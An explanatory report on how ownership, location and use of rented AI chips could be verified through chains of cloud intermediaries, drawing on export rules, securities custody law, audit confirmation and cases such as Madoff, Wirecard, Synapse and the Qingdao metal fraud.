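# Verifying ownership and location of AI compute held through cloud intermediaries

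## The chain between the owner of a chip and its user

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. They sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, and the largest data centres hold tens of thousands of them. These data centres are expensive to build, so many AI developers rent compute instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a compute provider houses the chips, supplies power and cooling, and sells access over the network as "infrastructure as a service". Customers run their own code on the provider's machines without ever seeing them.

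Renting separates the user of a chip from its owner, and loans and resale separate them further. One company may own the chips, a second may have lent money against them, a third may house them, a fourth may rent them out, and a fifth may run its models on them. Any firm between the owner and the final user is an intermediary. Outsiders depend on these firms for information about the chips, but each firm sees only part of the arrangement, and some have reasons to hide what they see.

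### Who asks, and what they need to know

Export authorities have the most pressing reason to trace the chain from a chip's owner to its user. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. BIS looks for diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip, or of its use, to a place or person the export terms did not allow. Diversion is common. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. BIS now has to track rented chips as well as shipped ones because of a rule on remote access that it issued on 19 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

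No AI treaty yet provides for inspections of data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that their rivals do the same, and such checks would start from the chips.

A lender that accepts servers as collateral wants to know that they exist, that the borrower owns them and has not pledged them to someone else, and that it could find them after a default. A customer with data-residency duties, such as a hospital that must keep patient records inside one country, needs to know where the machine is but may not care who owns it.

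Together, these parties ask four questions: whether the chips exist, where they are, who owns them and who uses them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* divides the export problem into end-location, end-user and end-use. The first two match the questions about location and user. Existence and ownership are questions from finance, but an export authority can hardly ignore them, because a chip that appears in a company's books but not in its building may not exist or may be in another country. End-use, meaning what the computing is for, is a separate question that bears on the other four mainly where it helps to show who the user is.

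All four questions concern chips that somebody has declared. A fifth, the question of completeness, is whether there are undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues say an inspector must establish both that the declared uses account for everything the known data centres do and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They limit the problem to large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

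An inspector can confirm that a chip exists by finding it, but failing to find more chips is little evidence that a declaration is complete, so completeness requires a different kind of evidence. A lender can mostly ignore a borrower's other chips because it is concerned with its own collateral, but for an export authority undeclared chips are nearly the whole problem, because smugglers don't declare what they hold.

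### Title, possession, control and right of use

A company that "has" chips may be in any of at least four legal and practical positions, and in the cloud business different firms often hold these positions.

Title is legal ownership, which carries the right to sell the chips or pledge them as collateral. Possession is physical custody, which a firm has when the servers are locked in its building. Control is the ability to administer the machine, which includes installing its software, deciding whose work it runs and cutting off a customer. A right of use is a contractual claim to computing time, usually against the provider rather than to any piece of hardware. A lender's security interest lets it take and sell the chips if the borrower defaults.

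US export law developed around the movement of goods, so for years it did not cover the right to use them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a firm providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the regulations because it shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore try to rent the same chip in a third country. The November rule is meant to address this gap.

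A data centre operator outside the United States that only hosts its tenants' servers may still face liability under US export controls. These controls attach to the items themselves, so they can apply to restricted chips that a tenant, or a tenant's own tenant, has brought into the building. An advisory on Mondaq (2026) notes that such operators may have assumed that export controls did not much concern them, and advises them to drop that assumption. It recommends that they know which GPUs they host, who owns them, who has access and for what purpose. An operator that provides only floor space, power and cooling may have no login to the machines, and would have to ask its tenants who uses them and why.

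### The links one by one

The full chain has ten links, though few real chains contain all of them. The table lists each firm's typical position and the records it would normally keep.

| Link | What it holds | Records it normally keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Title until the first sale | Chip identifiers, the buyer of each batch |
| Server maker | Title and possession until sale | Which chips went into which server, serial numbers, delivery addresses |
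| Distributor | Usually title, sometimes possession, for a short time | Invoices, customs and export papers |
| Owner or leasing company | Title | Purchase invoices, asset register, leases, insurance |
| Lender | Security interest | Loan agreement, list of pledged equipment |
| Data centre operator | Possession | Rack plans, delivery and entry logs, power readings |
| Cloud provider | Control of the machine | Customer accounts, logs of which job ran where, bills |
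| Reseller | A right of use, which it sells on | Contract with the provider, contracts with tenants, payments |
| Tenant | A right of use | Contract, invoices, its own list of users |
| Final user | Actual use, often with no contract with the firms above the tenant | Its own code, data and job records |

Tavenner, interviewing a researcher on chip tracking, reports that chip designers often do not sell directly to end users. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a hardware reseller before reaching its owner, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of the chips that US designers sell abroad are also made abroad, so many of them never cross a US border, where officers could stop them.

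The server maker's record matters because it links individual chips to the serial number on the outside of a box. Without it, someone who counts boxes has to take their contents on trust. US authorities have not relied on trade paperwork alone. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays a Reuters report that they hid location trackers in the packaging of selected shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and contained NVIDIA and AMD chips.

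The exporter, or the firm that re-exports from a third country, must obtain an export licence, and later recipients must prevent diversion, according to the advisory on Mondaq. Neither duty creates a continuous record of who owns the chips. In June 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) was still recommending that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership. Without such a requirement, a second-hand sale between two foreign companies may be recorded only in their own books.

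Once the servers are running, the cloud provider has the most detailed records. Heim and colleagues point out that providers must log usage to bill customers, manage their machines and show that they delivered the promised service. At a minimum, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. These records identify only the provider's direct customer. If that customer is a reseller, the tenants' names are in the reseller's accounts. The final user may in turn be an affiliate of the tenant or a client for whom the tenant trains models.

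The chain is very short when a company owns its chips, runs its own data centres and uses the capacity itself, as a few of the largest technology companies do. Heim and colleagues insist that a firm should not escape oversight by calling its use internal. A short chain has fewer places to hide a customer, but it also produces fewer independent records. Reconciliation, the comparison of two separately kept records of the same holding, needs two firms, preferably with different interests.

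### Dedicated servers, reserved capacity and on-demand hours

How much a rental contract reveals about particular chips depends on what the provider has sold.

A dedicated server is a whole physical machine that the provider sets aside for one customer. The contract can list the machine's serial number, which the server maker's records link to the chips inside. The provider has to amend the list when it replaces a broken machine, but at any given moment the customer is renting a specific set of chips.

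A customer who reserves capacity is promised a number of chips rather than specific ones, for example 500 chips of a given model in a given region for a year. The provider chooses the machines and may move the customer between them to make repairs or use the building more efficiently. A provider could promise the same chips to two customers, and neither would notice until both wanted full capacity on the same day.

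On-demand rental ties a customer to a particular chip even more loosely. Spheron's vendor page, *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, offers the H100, a widely used data-centre chip, with billing by the minute and no contract. Scheduling software assigns a free chip when the customer starts work and takes it back when the customer stops, so the customer may get a different chip the next day. Several customers may also share one chip, since NVIDIA's specification allows an H100 to be divided into as many as seven separate instances. Only the provider's log then connects a customer with a chip. If the log survives and has not been falsified, an investigator can work out later which chips reserved and on-demand customers used.

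Of the three kinds of rental, only a dedicated server lets an examiner identify specific chips from the contract itself. Under the other two, when a company claims to "have" 500 chips in the cloud, there may be no particular 500 chips to look for. An examiner should therefore find out which kind of rental the company means before trying to verify anything.

### Measuring capacity

Chip counts alone mislead, because chips differ widely in power. US export law therefore uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register (2025) defines as:

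TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them. The calculation covers all processing units on the chip.

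For the H100 in its SXM version, the one built for large servers, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures carry an asterisk. University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of the university's own cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and that the ordinary values are half as large. The legal definition takes the ordinary, or "dense", values:

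- at 16 bits: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100 SXM thus has a TPP of about 15,830, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest chip controls begin. Using the headline figure from the data sheet gives 31,664, which is double the correct value. The PCIe card, also sold as an H100, has a TPP of about 12,100 on the Tübingen figures, so an inventory that lists only "2,048 H100s" leaves roughly a quarter of the capacity in doubt. TPP measures peak performance rather than use, so an idle chip has the same TPP as one that runs all day.

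### A hypothetical chain in Johor

A leasing company owns 2,048 H100 SXM chips in 256 servers and has pledged them to a lender. An operator leases the servers from it, houses them in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and sells access to them. The operator rents 1,536 of the chips to a reseller, which rents 500 to one tenant and 500 to another. The tenants have different names and directors but the same ultimate parent company, headquartered in China.

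| Holding | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing company | 2,048 | 32.4 million |
| Reseller | 1,536 | 24.3 million |
| Each tenant | 500 | 7.9 million |
| Both tenants together | 1,000 | 15.8 million |

The tenants' place of incorporation does not decide their status. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (Wise, 2026) reports May 2026 guidance that the chip licence requirement applies worldwide based on where a company is headquartered. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), the November rule requires companies with a parent in China to have a licence for access above 12 million TPP, a threshold that 758 of these chips would exceed. Each tenant is well below the threshold but the two together are well above it, and nobody will think to add them up without knowing that they share a parent.

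It is quite possible that nobody in the chain knows. The lender has a list of 2,048 serial numbers but no tenants' names. The operator can show an inspector every rack and truthfully say that its customer is the reseller. The reseller knows two tenants but may never have asked who owns them. The parent knows that its subsidiaries rent 1,000 chips but may not know that the chips are in Johor. Every firm could answer honestly from its own records without giving BIS the one fact it needs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that own, operate, finance or supply data centres outside the United States to review their customers for such ownership. In Johor, that advice applies to at least the leasing company, the lender and the operator, none of which deals with the tenants.

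The reseller's 1,536 chips fill exactly 192 servers, so the operator could identify them by listing the servers' serial numbers. But 500 chips fill sixty-two and a half servers, so the two tenants must either share a server or each have half of a separate one. In both cases, a list of whole servers cannot show which chips each tenant has.

The operator has kept 512 chips, and the reseller has 536 that it has not rented to either tenant. Those 536 chips total 8.5 million TPP, more than either tenant rents. They may be idle, or they may be serving a third customer whom the reseller has not mentioned. Even a perfect count of the servers in Johor would be the same in both cases.

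## How securities held by custodians are proved

An investor who buys a listed share through a broker is in much the same position as the lender in Johor. Several firms stand between her and the company, each knows only its own customers, and her name is not on the company's register. Securities markets have worked this way for decades, and the shares that brokers report to their customers usually exist. A custodian is a firm that holds an asset for someone else and must account for it. A custodian's own books are weak proof that it has the asset, so regulators and auditors compare them with the books of the firms above and below it in the chain.

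### From the register to the investor

A US company's share register, which a transfer agent usually keeps, lists the legal holders of its shares. For most listed US companies, the largest legal holder is Cede & Co., the nominee of the Depository Trust Company, the US central securities depository. A nominee is registered as the holder on someone else's behalf. The depository holds shares for banks and brokers and settles trades between them by changing entries in its own books, so millions of shares can change hands in a day while the company's register stays the same.

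The custodian bank's account at the depository covers all the bank's clients. One of those clients is a broker, and only the broker's ledger contains the investor's name. Many US brokers have their own accounts at the depository, which makes the chain one firm shorter. Lawyers call the arrangement indirect holding.

The custodian bank would normally keep the broker's shares in an omnibus account, which pools many clients' holdings and leaves the individual records to the broker. If 3,000 of the broker's customers own the company's shares, the bank's ledger shows only the broker and the total. With a segregated account, the bank's ledger has a separate line for the investor. Omnibus accounts are cheaper to run because the broker can settle trades between its customers without involving the bank. Article 38 of the EU's regulation on central securities depositories (Regulation 909/2014) requires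 a depository's participants to offer their clients both kinds of account and to explain the costs and risks of each.

A segregated account lets an outsider ask the bank about the investor's holding without relying on the broker. If the broker uses her shares to settle someone else's trade, the transfer will appear in a ledger that the broker does not control. The account does not set particular shares aside, because a company's ordinary shares are interchangeable.

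### What the investor owns

In the United States, the investor's rights come from Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact, often with their own section numbers. Under Article 8, her position is a "security entitlement" and her broker is a "securities intermediary".

The entitlement is mainly a claim on her own broker. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Duty of Securities Intermediary to Maintain Financial Asset*, the broker must promptly obtain and maintain enough of the asset to match all the entitlements it has given its customers. It may do this through other intermediaries, but it may not pledge the asset for its own borrowing unless the customers agree.

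In the version of this duty that the Maine Legislature publishes, a broker need only exercise due care by reasonable commercial standards, unless it has agreed otherwise with its customer. A broker that chose its custodian sensibly may therefore have met the duty even if the custodian later lost the shares.

Article 8 also protects the shares from the broker's creditors. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Property Interest of Entitlement Holder in Financial Asset Held by Securities Intermediary*, a broker's holdings of a given security belong to its customers to the extent needed to cover their entitlements. This includes shares the broker bought for itself. If there are still too few shares, customers divide them pro rata, regardless of who bought first. The main exception, in section 8-511, is that a secured lender that has taken control of pledged shares generally ranks ahead of the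 customers, so customers can lose their shares if the broker pledges them without permission.

Recovering shares from whoever has them now is difficult. According to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 8.503*, a customer can enforce their interest against a purchaser only if the intermediary is in insolvency proceedings, has too few shares for its customers, and broke its duty by transferring them. Even then, under Public.Law's *Property Interest of Entitlement Holder in Financial Asset held by Securities Intermediary*, which reproduces New York's text, a purchaser is protected if it paid value, obtained control and did not collude with the intermediary. An ordinary buyer on an exchange meets these conditions. Investors therefore depend heavily on somebody noticing a shortage while the intermediary is still in business and can cover it.

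### The broker's daily calculation

Rule 15c3-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to calculate daily whether they hold enough securities for their customers. Under the rule, published in the eCFR as *Customer protection—reserves and custody of securities*, a broker must have physical possession or control of all "fully paid" and "excess margin" securities that it carries for customers. Excess margin securities are the portion of a borrowing customer's securities worth more than 140 percent of the customer's debt to the broker. If a customer owes $10,000 and has $30,000 of shares in a margin account, the broker may use $14,000 worth to finance itself but must keep the other $16,000 worth in its possession or control.

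A broker has control of securities when they are held in one of the places on a list. A clearing corporation qualifies if the broker's books identify the customers entitled to the securities. A bank qualifies if it has acknowledged in writing that neither it nor anyone claiming through it has a lien on them. An omnibus account at another broker qualifies if the first broker has instructed the second to keep the securities free of any claim. A foreign custodian needs the SEC's designation. *Segregation of Assets and Customer Protection*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes a parallel requirement for customers' cash, under which the broker must keep a reserve in a special bank account that at least equals the net cash it owes them.

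Each business day the broker compares the number of shares it should have had in these places at the previous close with the number it did have. If it had too few and has pledged shares of the same issue to a lender, it must give the order to release them by the next business day and get them back within two business days after that. If it has lent the shares out, it has five business days after giving the order to get them back. If a seller has failed to deliver for more than 30 calendar days, the broker must promptly take steps to get the shares, for instance through a buy-in, in which it buys replacements in the market and charges the seller.

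These deadlines are strict, but the broker makes the calculation from its own "books or records", so a broker with false books can pass the test every day.

### Counts by people who do not keep the books

The SEC therefore also requires brokers to count the securities they hold. Before it adopted Rule 17a-13, according to an SEC filing on the rule, many brokers could not locate securities that belonged to their customers, and others held large quantities without knowing whose they were. To catch both problems, the counters have to look in the vault for each recorded security and also check that each security in the vault is recorded.

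FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-13 and Related Interpretations* (2023) describes the procedure for brokers. Once a quarter, a broker must physically examine and count all the securities it holds. For securities outside its possession, such as those it has pledged, lent or deposited elsewhere, it must check the detailed records against its ledgers. It must also verify any that have been in that status for more than 30 days. The broker then has seven business days to enter any unresolved difference in a special account. Under a 1979 SEC letter, it must deduct such differences from its net capital, the financial cushion that brokers have to maintain, even if no customer has asked for the missing securities.

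The rule bars people who regularly look after the securities or keep the records from making or supervising the count. When a broker has lent or borrowed securities through an electronic service called LOANET, a statement from the service is sufficient only if the counterparty has verified and signed it. The broker's own employees may still do the counting, so the rule protects far better against a dishonest clerk than against a dishonest owner.

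Counts must be two to four months apart, which leaves time for securities to go missing and be returned between them. If the date is predictable, a firm can also borrow any missing securities for the day of the count.

### Investment advisers and the surprise examination

SEC Rule 206(4)-2, the custody rule, generally requires an investment adviser who can withdraw clients' assets to keep them with a "qualified custodian", typically a bank or a registered broker. The adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends each client a statement at least once a quarter, listing every security and every transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). A client who receives reports from both the adviser and the custodian can compare the two.

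With some exceptions, an independent public accountant must also verify the clients' assets once a year. SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 Supporting Statement* (2025) calls this a surprise examination, because the accountant chooses the date and gives the adviser no notice. If the adviser or a related firm is the custodian, the adviser must also obtain an accountant's report on the internal controls over custody. For investment funds that keep their own securities, eCFR's *Custody of investments by registered management investment company* requires three examinations a year, at least two of them without notice.

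The SEC may soon change parts of this. Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026) describes a proposal of 1 October 2026 that would, among other changes, let advisers keep certain crypto-assets themselves while no qualified custodian is available. The proposal would also stop requiring some accountants who do custody work to be registered with, and inspected by, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors. Those accountants would still have to be independent, according to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), which reports the SEC's reasoning that PCAOB inspections do not cover these engagements anyway. The comment period runs to 7 December 2026, and the existing rule applies in the meantime, as Gesmer Updegrove's *The SEC Wants To Make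 Crypto Custody Easier* (2026) notes.

### Asking the custodian directly

When another firm holds a company's asset, the company's auditor can ask that firm about it, which auditors call confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the confirmation standard for audits of US public companies, applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by third parties, the auditor must either confirm it or look it up directly in the records of a knowledgeable outside source, a requirement that the Federal Register (2023) lists as new.

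Most of the standard is about keeping the audited company out of the correspondence between the auditor and the confirming party. The auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the request directly to the confirming party and receives the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the confirming party to send it again. If no reply arrives, or the only answer is oral, the auditor must treat it as a nonresponse. The auditor should look for signs of tampering, such as a reply from a different address, and consider whether the confirming party has reasons to give a misleading answer. The auditor must not use an electronic platform for the correspondence if the company could override the platform's controls.

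The wording of the request also affects the quality of the evidence. A bank asked "Do you agree that the balance is $40 million?" may say yes without checking. A blank form, on which the bank fills in the figure, may produce better evidence, although the PCAOB acknowledges that fewer recipients may reply. Asking the bank to reply only if it disagrees produces weaker evidence than either method, because silence can mean that nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient on their own.

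Auditors can also ask about claims against an asset. The PCAOB gives assets pledged as collateral as an example of what confirmation can establish, and suggests also asking a bank that holds a company's cash about the company's loans and guarantees. A bank that confirms only the balance may not mention its own claim on that money.

All these methods would work for chips with little change. A lender could write directly to the data centre operator and ask it to list the serial numbers of the chips it houses for the borrower, rather than confirm a list the borrower supplied. The lender could also ask whether anyone else has claimed the chips.

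### Daily reconciliation and a worked example

Confirmations and counts are occasional, but Article 37 of the EU regulation requires the depository, at the top of the chain, to check each issue of securities at least once a day. The number of securities submitted to the depository must equal the sum of those in its participants' accounts. The article also forbids overdrafts, debit balances and the creation of securities inside the settlement system. If a depository finds that securities have appeared or vanished without cause and cannot fix the error by the end of the next business day, it must suspend settlement in that issue under Delegated Regulation 2017/392, which sets out detailed rules under the regulation.

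The daily check covers only the depository's own tier. Checking that the broker at the bottom has enough shares is left to the broker and its custodian, and requires reconciling each ledger with the next. Suppose the depository's nominee has 8 million of the hypothetical company's 10 million shares, and the three ledgers below the register contain the following entries at the close of the same day.

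| Ledger | Owed to its own clients | Recorded as held one tier up |
|---|---|---|
| Depository | 8,000,000, of which 900,000 to the custodian bank | 8,000,000 on the company's register |
| Custodian bank | 900,000, of which 120,000 to the broker | 900,000 at the depository |
| Broker | 126,000 to its customers | 126,000 at the custodian bank |

Every row balances, so an examiner who visited only the broker would find 126,000 shares owed and 126,000 apparently held, and one who visited only the bank would also find nothing wrong. But the broker records 126,000 shares at the custodian bank, while the bank records only 120,000 owed to the broker, so comparing the two records shows that the broker is 6,000 shares short.

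The next step is to explain the difference, which does not by itself prove a loss. Suppose the broker has credited customers with 1,500 shares that a seller will deliver tomorrow, and both the seller's record and the depository's pending instructions confirm this. That leaves 4,500 shares to explain. The bank's transaction history shows that the broker moved exactly 4,500 shares to a lender three weeks ago as collateral for a loan and never entered the transfer in its own books.

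If the broker failed after the 1,500 shares had arrived, it would have 121,500 shares to meet claims for 126,000. Under Article 8's pro rata rule, each customer would have an interest in about 96.4 percent of the shares she was owed. An investor owed 1,000 shares would be about 36 short, and the lender with control of the missing 4,500 would probably keep them. If a US broker were liquidated, the Securities Investor Protection Act would also protect the investor. Under the Act, customers share in a common pool, and an industry fund makes up each customer's losses up to $500,000.

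The comparison works only if the broker lists all its customers. If it left out a few clients with 6,000 shares between them, its ledger would total 120,000 and match the bank's. The bank could not detect the omission because it sees only an omnibus total. Only the missing clients could expose it, by comparing their own statements with the list the broker gave the examiner. Proof of reserves, the crypto industry's attempt at the same comparison, has the same problem.

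The examiner also needs figures from all custodians for the same time. If the examiner took one figure in the morning and another in the afternoon, the broker could move a block of shares between the two custodians and have it counted twice.

### Madoff, Wirecard and Synapse

Bernard Madoff's New York firm managed its clients' money and also acted as their custodian. At the end of November 2008, shortly before his arrest, its statements showed about $64.8 billion in customer accounts, but almost none of the securities existed. Customers' actual losses, meaning the money they had put in and not taken out, were between $17 billion and $20 billion. The liquidation trustee has since recovered more than $14 billion of that.

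Madoff's firm was a registered broker, so the rules on possession, control and quarterly counts already applied to it. But it had no independent custodian, and nobody compared its books with the depository's. One enquiry to the depository would have ended the fraud, but the SEC's Inspector General described in 2009 how examiners had repeatedly missed the chance to make one. In one case from 2005, the statements of a single client fund showed about $2.5 billion of large US companies' shares, while the depository's records for Madoff's entire firm showed less than 1 percent of that amount.

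In 2003, the SEC amended the custody rule to exempt an adviser from the surprise examination if a qualified custodian sent statements directly to clients. When the custodian was the adviser's own brokerage, those statements gave clients no independent check on the adviser. The SEC amended the rule again in 2009, extending the annual surprise examination to advisers with custody of client assets. Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule* links the 2009 amendments to the frauds of Madoff and Allen Stanford.

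Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in accounts that trustees managed for it at banks in Asia. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not obtain sufficient evidence that the money was there. Two banks in the Philippines said that documents in their names were false, and within days Wirecard conceded that the balances probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. The *Financial Times* reported that month that for several years EY had relied on papers and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of directly asking a Singapore bank about money supposedly on deposit there.

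Wirecard's auditor lacked direct confirmation from the bank. American audit standards did not govern Wirecard's accounts, but an auditor following AS 2310 today would have to get the bank's answer without going through the company, or view the account in the bank's own system. The auditor would also have to consider whether a trustee chosen and paid by the company was free to tell the truth. Adding the trustee as an intermediary made the evidence look more independent than it was. A data centre operator's letter also looks more independent than it is when it reaches a lender through the borrower.

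The collapse of Synapse, an American company that connected consumer finance apps to banks, shows that ownership records can fail even when the money exists. The banks held the apps' customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger that divided each pool among individuals. Synapse was not a bank, although it had an affiliate that was a registered broker. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. When its systems and its working relations with the banks broke down that May, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million.

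The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. The banks disagreed about which of them should have held the missing money. Federal deposit insurance paid nothing because it covers bank failures, and no bank had failed.

The banks would have found the gap while it was small if they had had direct access to the customer ledger and had reconciled it with their own balances every day. In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to require both for accounts of this kind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Synapse in August 2025 and agreed to settle for a penalty of one dollar. Synapse had no money left to pay customers, and the penalty was meant to make them eligible for compensation from the bureau's fund for victims.

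Synapse is probably the closest of these cases to a chain of compute resellers. Regulated firms held real assets and the customers were real, but the only record connecting them belonged to an intermediary that failed.

### What the system rests on, and how much of it compute has

Custody works for securities because of four conditions, of which compute meets only a few, and those in part.

The most important safeguard in proving securities holdings is a closed register. A company knows how many shares it has issued, the ledgers below the register must add up to that number, and a share that appears on no ledger does not exist. For compute, chip makers' records provide a starting total, but there is no central record of later sales. A chip registry would provide one by recording each chip's identifier, owner and declared location, and updating the record at every transfer. Even then the analogy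 would be incomplete, because an unregistered or smuggled chip works just as well as a registered one.

Securities also pass through licensed intermediaries, which must let regulators inspect their records and can be put out of business if they refuse. In the United States, a firm that rents out computing capacity needs no licence like a broker's. Export controls may require it to know its customers, but no equivalent of Rule 15c3-3 requires a reseller to show each day that it has the capacity it has sold.

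Insolvency law helps the owners of chips more than the users. If a data centre operator fails, a leasing company can normally reclaim servers that it can identify as its own, and a lender with a properly registered security interest can enforce it. Serial numbers make this easier than with shares. A customer with only a right of use has no such claim to the hardware. If the provider sold the same capacity twice, no rule like those in Article 8 divides the chips between the two customers.

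The fourth condition is that the units are interchangeable. A broker that is 4,500 shares short can buy 4,500 others, and its customers have lost nothing. Chips of the same model are nearly interchangeable for someone who only wants computing done, and a provider can replace a broken one without harming the customer. A lender has more reason to care about a chip's age and condition. For an export authority, the chips are not interchangeable. If an operator in Johor lets 500 chips go to China and buys 500 new ones, its inventory balances again, but the first 500 are still in China.

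## How stored goods, pledged assets and crypto-assets are proved

Unlike a share, which is a ledger entry, a chip is a physical object that can be moved, and its owner can also borrow against it. Metal and grain have long raised the same problem, because traders store them in other firms' buildings and pledge them to banks that rarely see them.

### Warehouse receipts

In a warehouse receipt, a warehouse operator acknowledges receiving certain goods and promises to deliver them to whoever is entitled to them. In the United States, under section 7-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a receipt should include the warehouse's location, a unique identification code and a description of the goods or their packaging. If the operator owns the goods, the receipt should also disclose that.

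A negotiable warehouse receipt promises delivery to the bearer or to a named person's order, so the holder can sell or pledge the goods by handing over the receipt, with an endorsement if it names someone. A bank that lends against 500 tonnes of copper would typically take a negotiable receipt and keep it until the borrower repays. Holding the receipt stops the borrower from giving it to a second bank or removing the copper, which the warehouse should release only to someone who surrenders the receipt. A non-negotiable receipt promises delivery to a named person, so the bank can ask the warehouse to issue it in the bank's own name.

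The receipt is good evidence that the warehouse accepted something, but weaker evidence of what it accepted. Under section 7-203, a warehouse is liable to a lender that relied in good faith on the receipt's description if the goods never arrived or were of a different kind. The warehouse can avoid this liability with conspicuous wording such as "said to contain". Similarly, a data centre operator that takes in sealed servers can vouch for 256 boxes with certain serial numbers, but probably not for the chips inside.

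A receipt also does not prove that the depositor owned the goods. If a thief stores stolen copper, the true owner can generally recover it from a lender that holds the receipt. If a warehouse issues two receipts for the same goods, the holder of the second usually has no right to the goods, only a claim for damages against the warehouse. That claim is worth little if the warehouse is insolvent.

### The same metal pledged several times

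In June 2014, traders and banks learned that the authorities at Qingdao, a port in eastern China, had stopped metal from leaving some of its warehouses. The authorities were investigating whether a trading company, Decheng Mining, had used duplicate warehouse receipts to pledge the same aluminium, alumina and copper to several lenders. Press reports traced the discovery to the detention of Chen Jihong, the owner of Decheng's group, in a separate corruption investigation, rather than to a lender's stock check. In 2018 a Chinese court sentenced him to 23 years in prison.

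The Chinese press reported that the group owed banks well over 10 billion yuan, about $1.6 billion at the time. Foreign firms also had claims on metal at the port, including Standard Bank, which reported an exposure of about $170 million. Citic Resources, a Hong Kong-listed trader, asked a court to secure some 223,000 tonnes of alumina it had stored there, but the court could not find about 123,000 tonnes of it.

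Stock checks offer little protection against fraud in which the same goods are pledged to several lenders. If three banks hold receipts for the same pile of aluminium and inspect it on different days, each will find the right quantity of metal in the right place. To discover the fraud, they would have to compare receipts or consult a register of all receipts outstanding at the port.

A lawsuit over the same metal showed that handing over genuine warehouse receipts may not count as delivering the goods. Citigroup had financed the trader Mercuria by buying metal that Mercuria agreed to buy back. When the fraud emerged, Citigroup tried to return the metal by handing over the receipts and claimed about $270 million. The High Court in London held in 2015 that this was not delivery, because the warehouses had not acknowledged that they now held the metal for Mercuria, a step lawyers call attornment.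 A lender to a chip owner would want a similar acknowledgement from the data centre operator, addressed to the lender and listing the servers it covers.

### Stones recorded as nickel

The London Metal Exchange (LME) has a central electronic register, which Qingdao lacked. Each warrant for metal in an LME-approved warehouse gives its holder a right to one specific lot, and the register records who holds each warrant. This makes it hard to pledge the same lot twice.

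On 17 March 2023 the London Metal Exchange (LME) announced that nine nickel warrants were invalid. They covered 54 tonnes, worth roughly $1.3 million, or about 0.14 percent of the nickel in its warehouses. According to press reports, the warrants belonged to JPMorgan, and the bags that were supposed to hold the nickel, in a Rotterdam warehouse run by Access World, contained stones. The problem was discovered when bags leaving the warehouse did not have the expected weight. The LME then told its warehouse operators to check all their bagged nickel, at least by weighing it.

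The LME's records of the owner, lot and location could all have been correct, because the error was in the contents of the bags. Similarly, a server could be in the right rack with the right serial number even though somebody had removed its GPUs. A chip registry would not reveal this unless someone also tested the machines.

### Tricolor and First Brands

Double pledging is also central to two American bankruptcies of September 2025. Tricolor sold used cars on credit and borrowed against both the cars and its customers' loans. In *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that by August 2025 the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. Prosecutors attribute the difference partly to double pledging and partly to false data that made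 near-worthless loans look acceptable.

Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Records Show Same Cars Tied to Thousands of Loans* (2025) describes an initial review after the bankruptcy, which found that at least 29,000 of some 70,000 active loans were tied to vehicles that already secured other debts. The matching details included vehicle identification numbers, which identify individual cars as serial numbers identify individual servers. Anyone with all the lenders' lists could have found the duplicates with a simple search.

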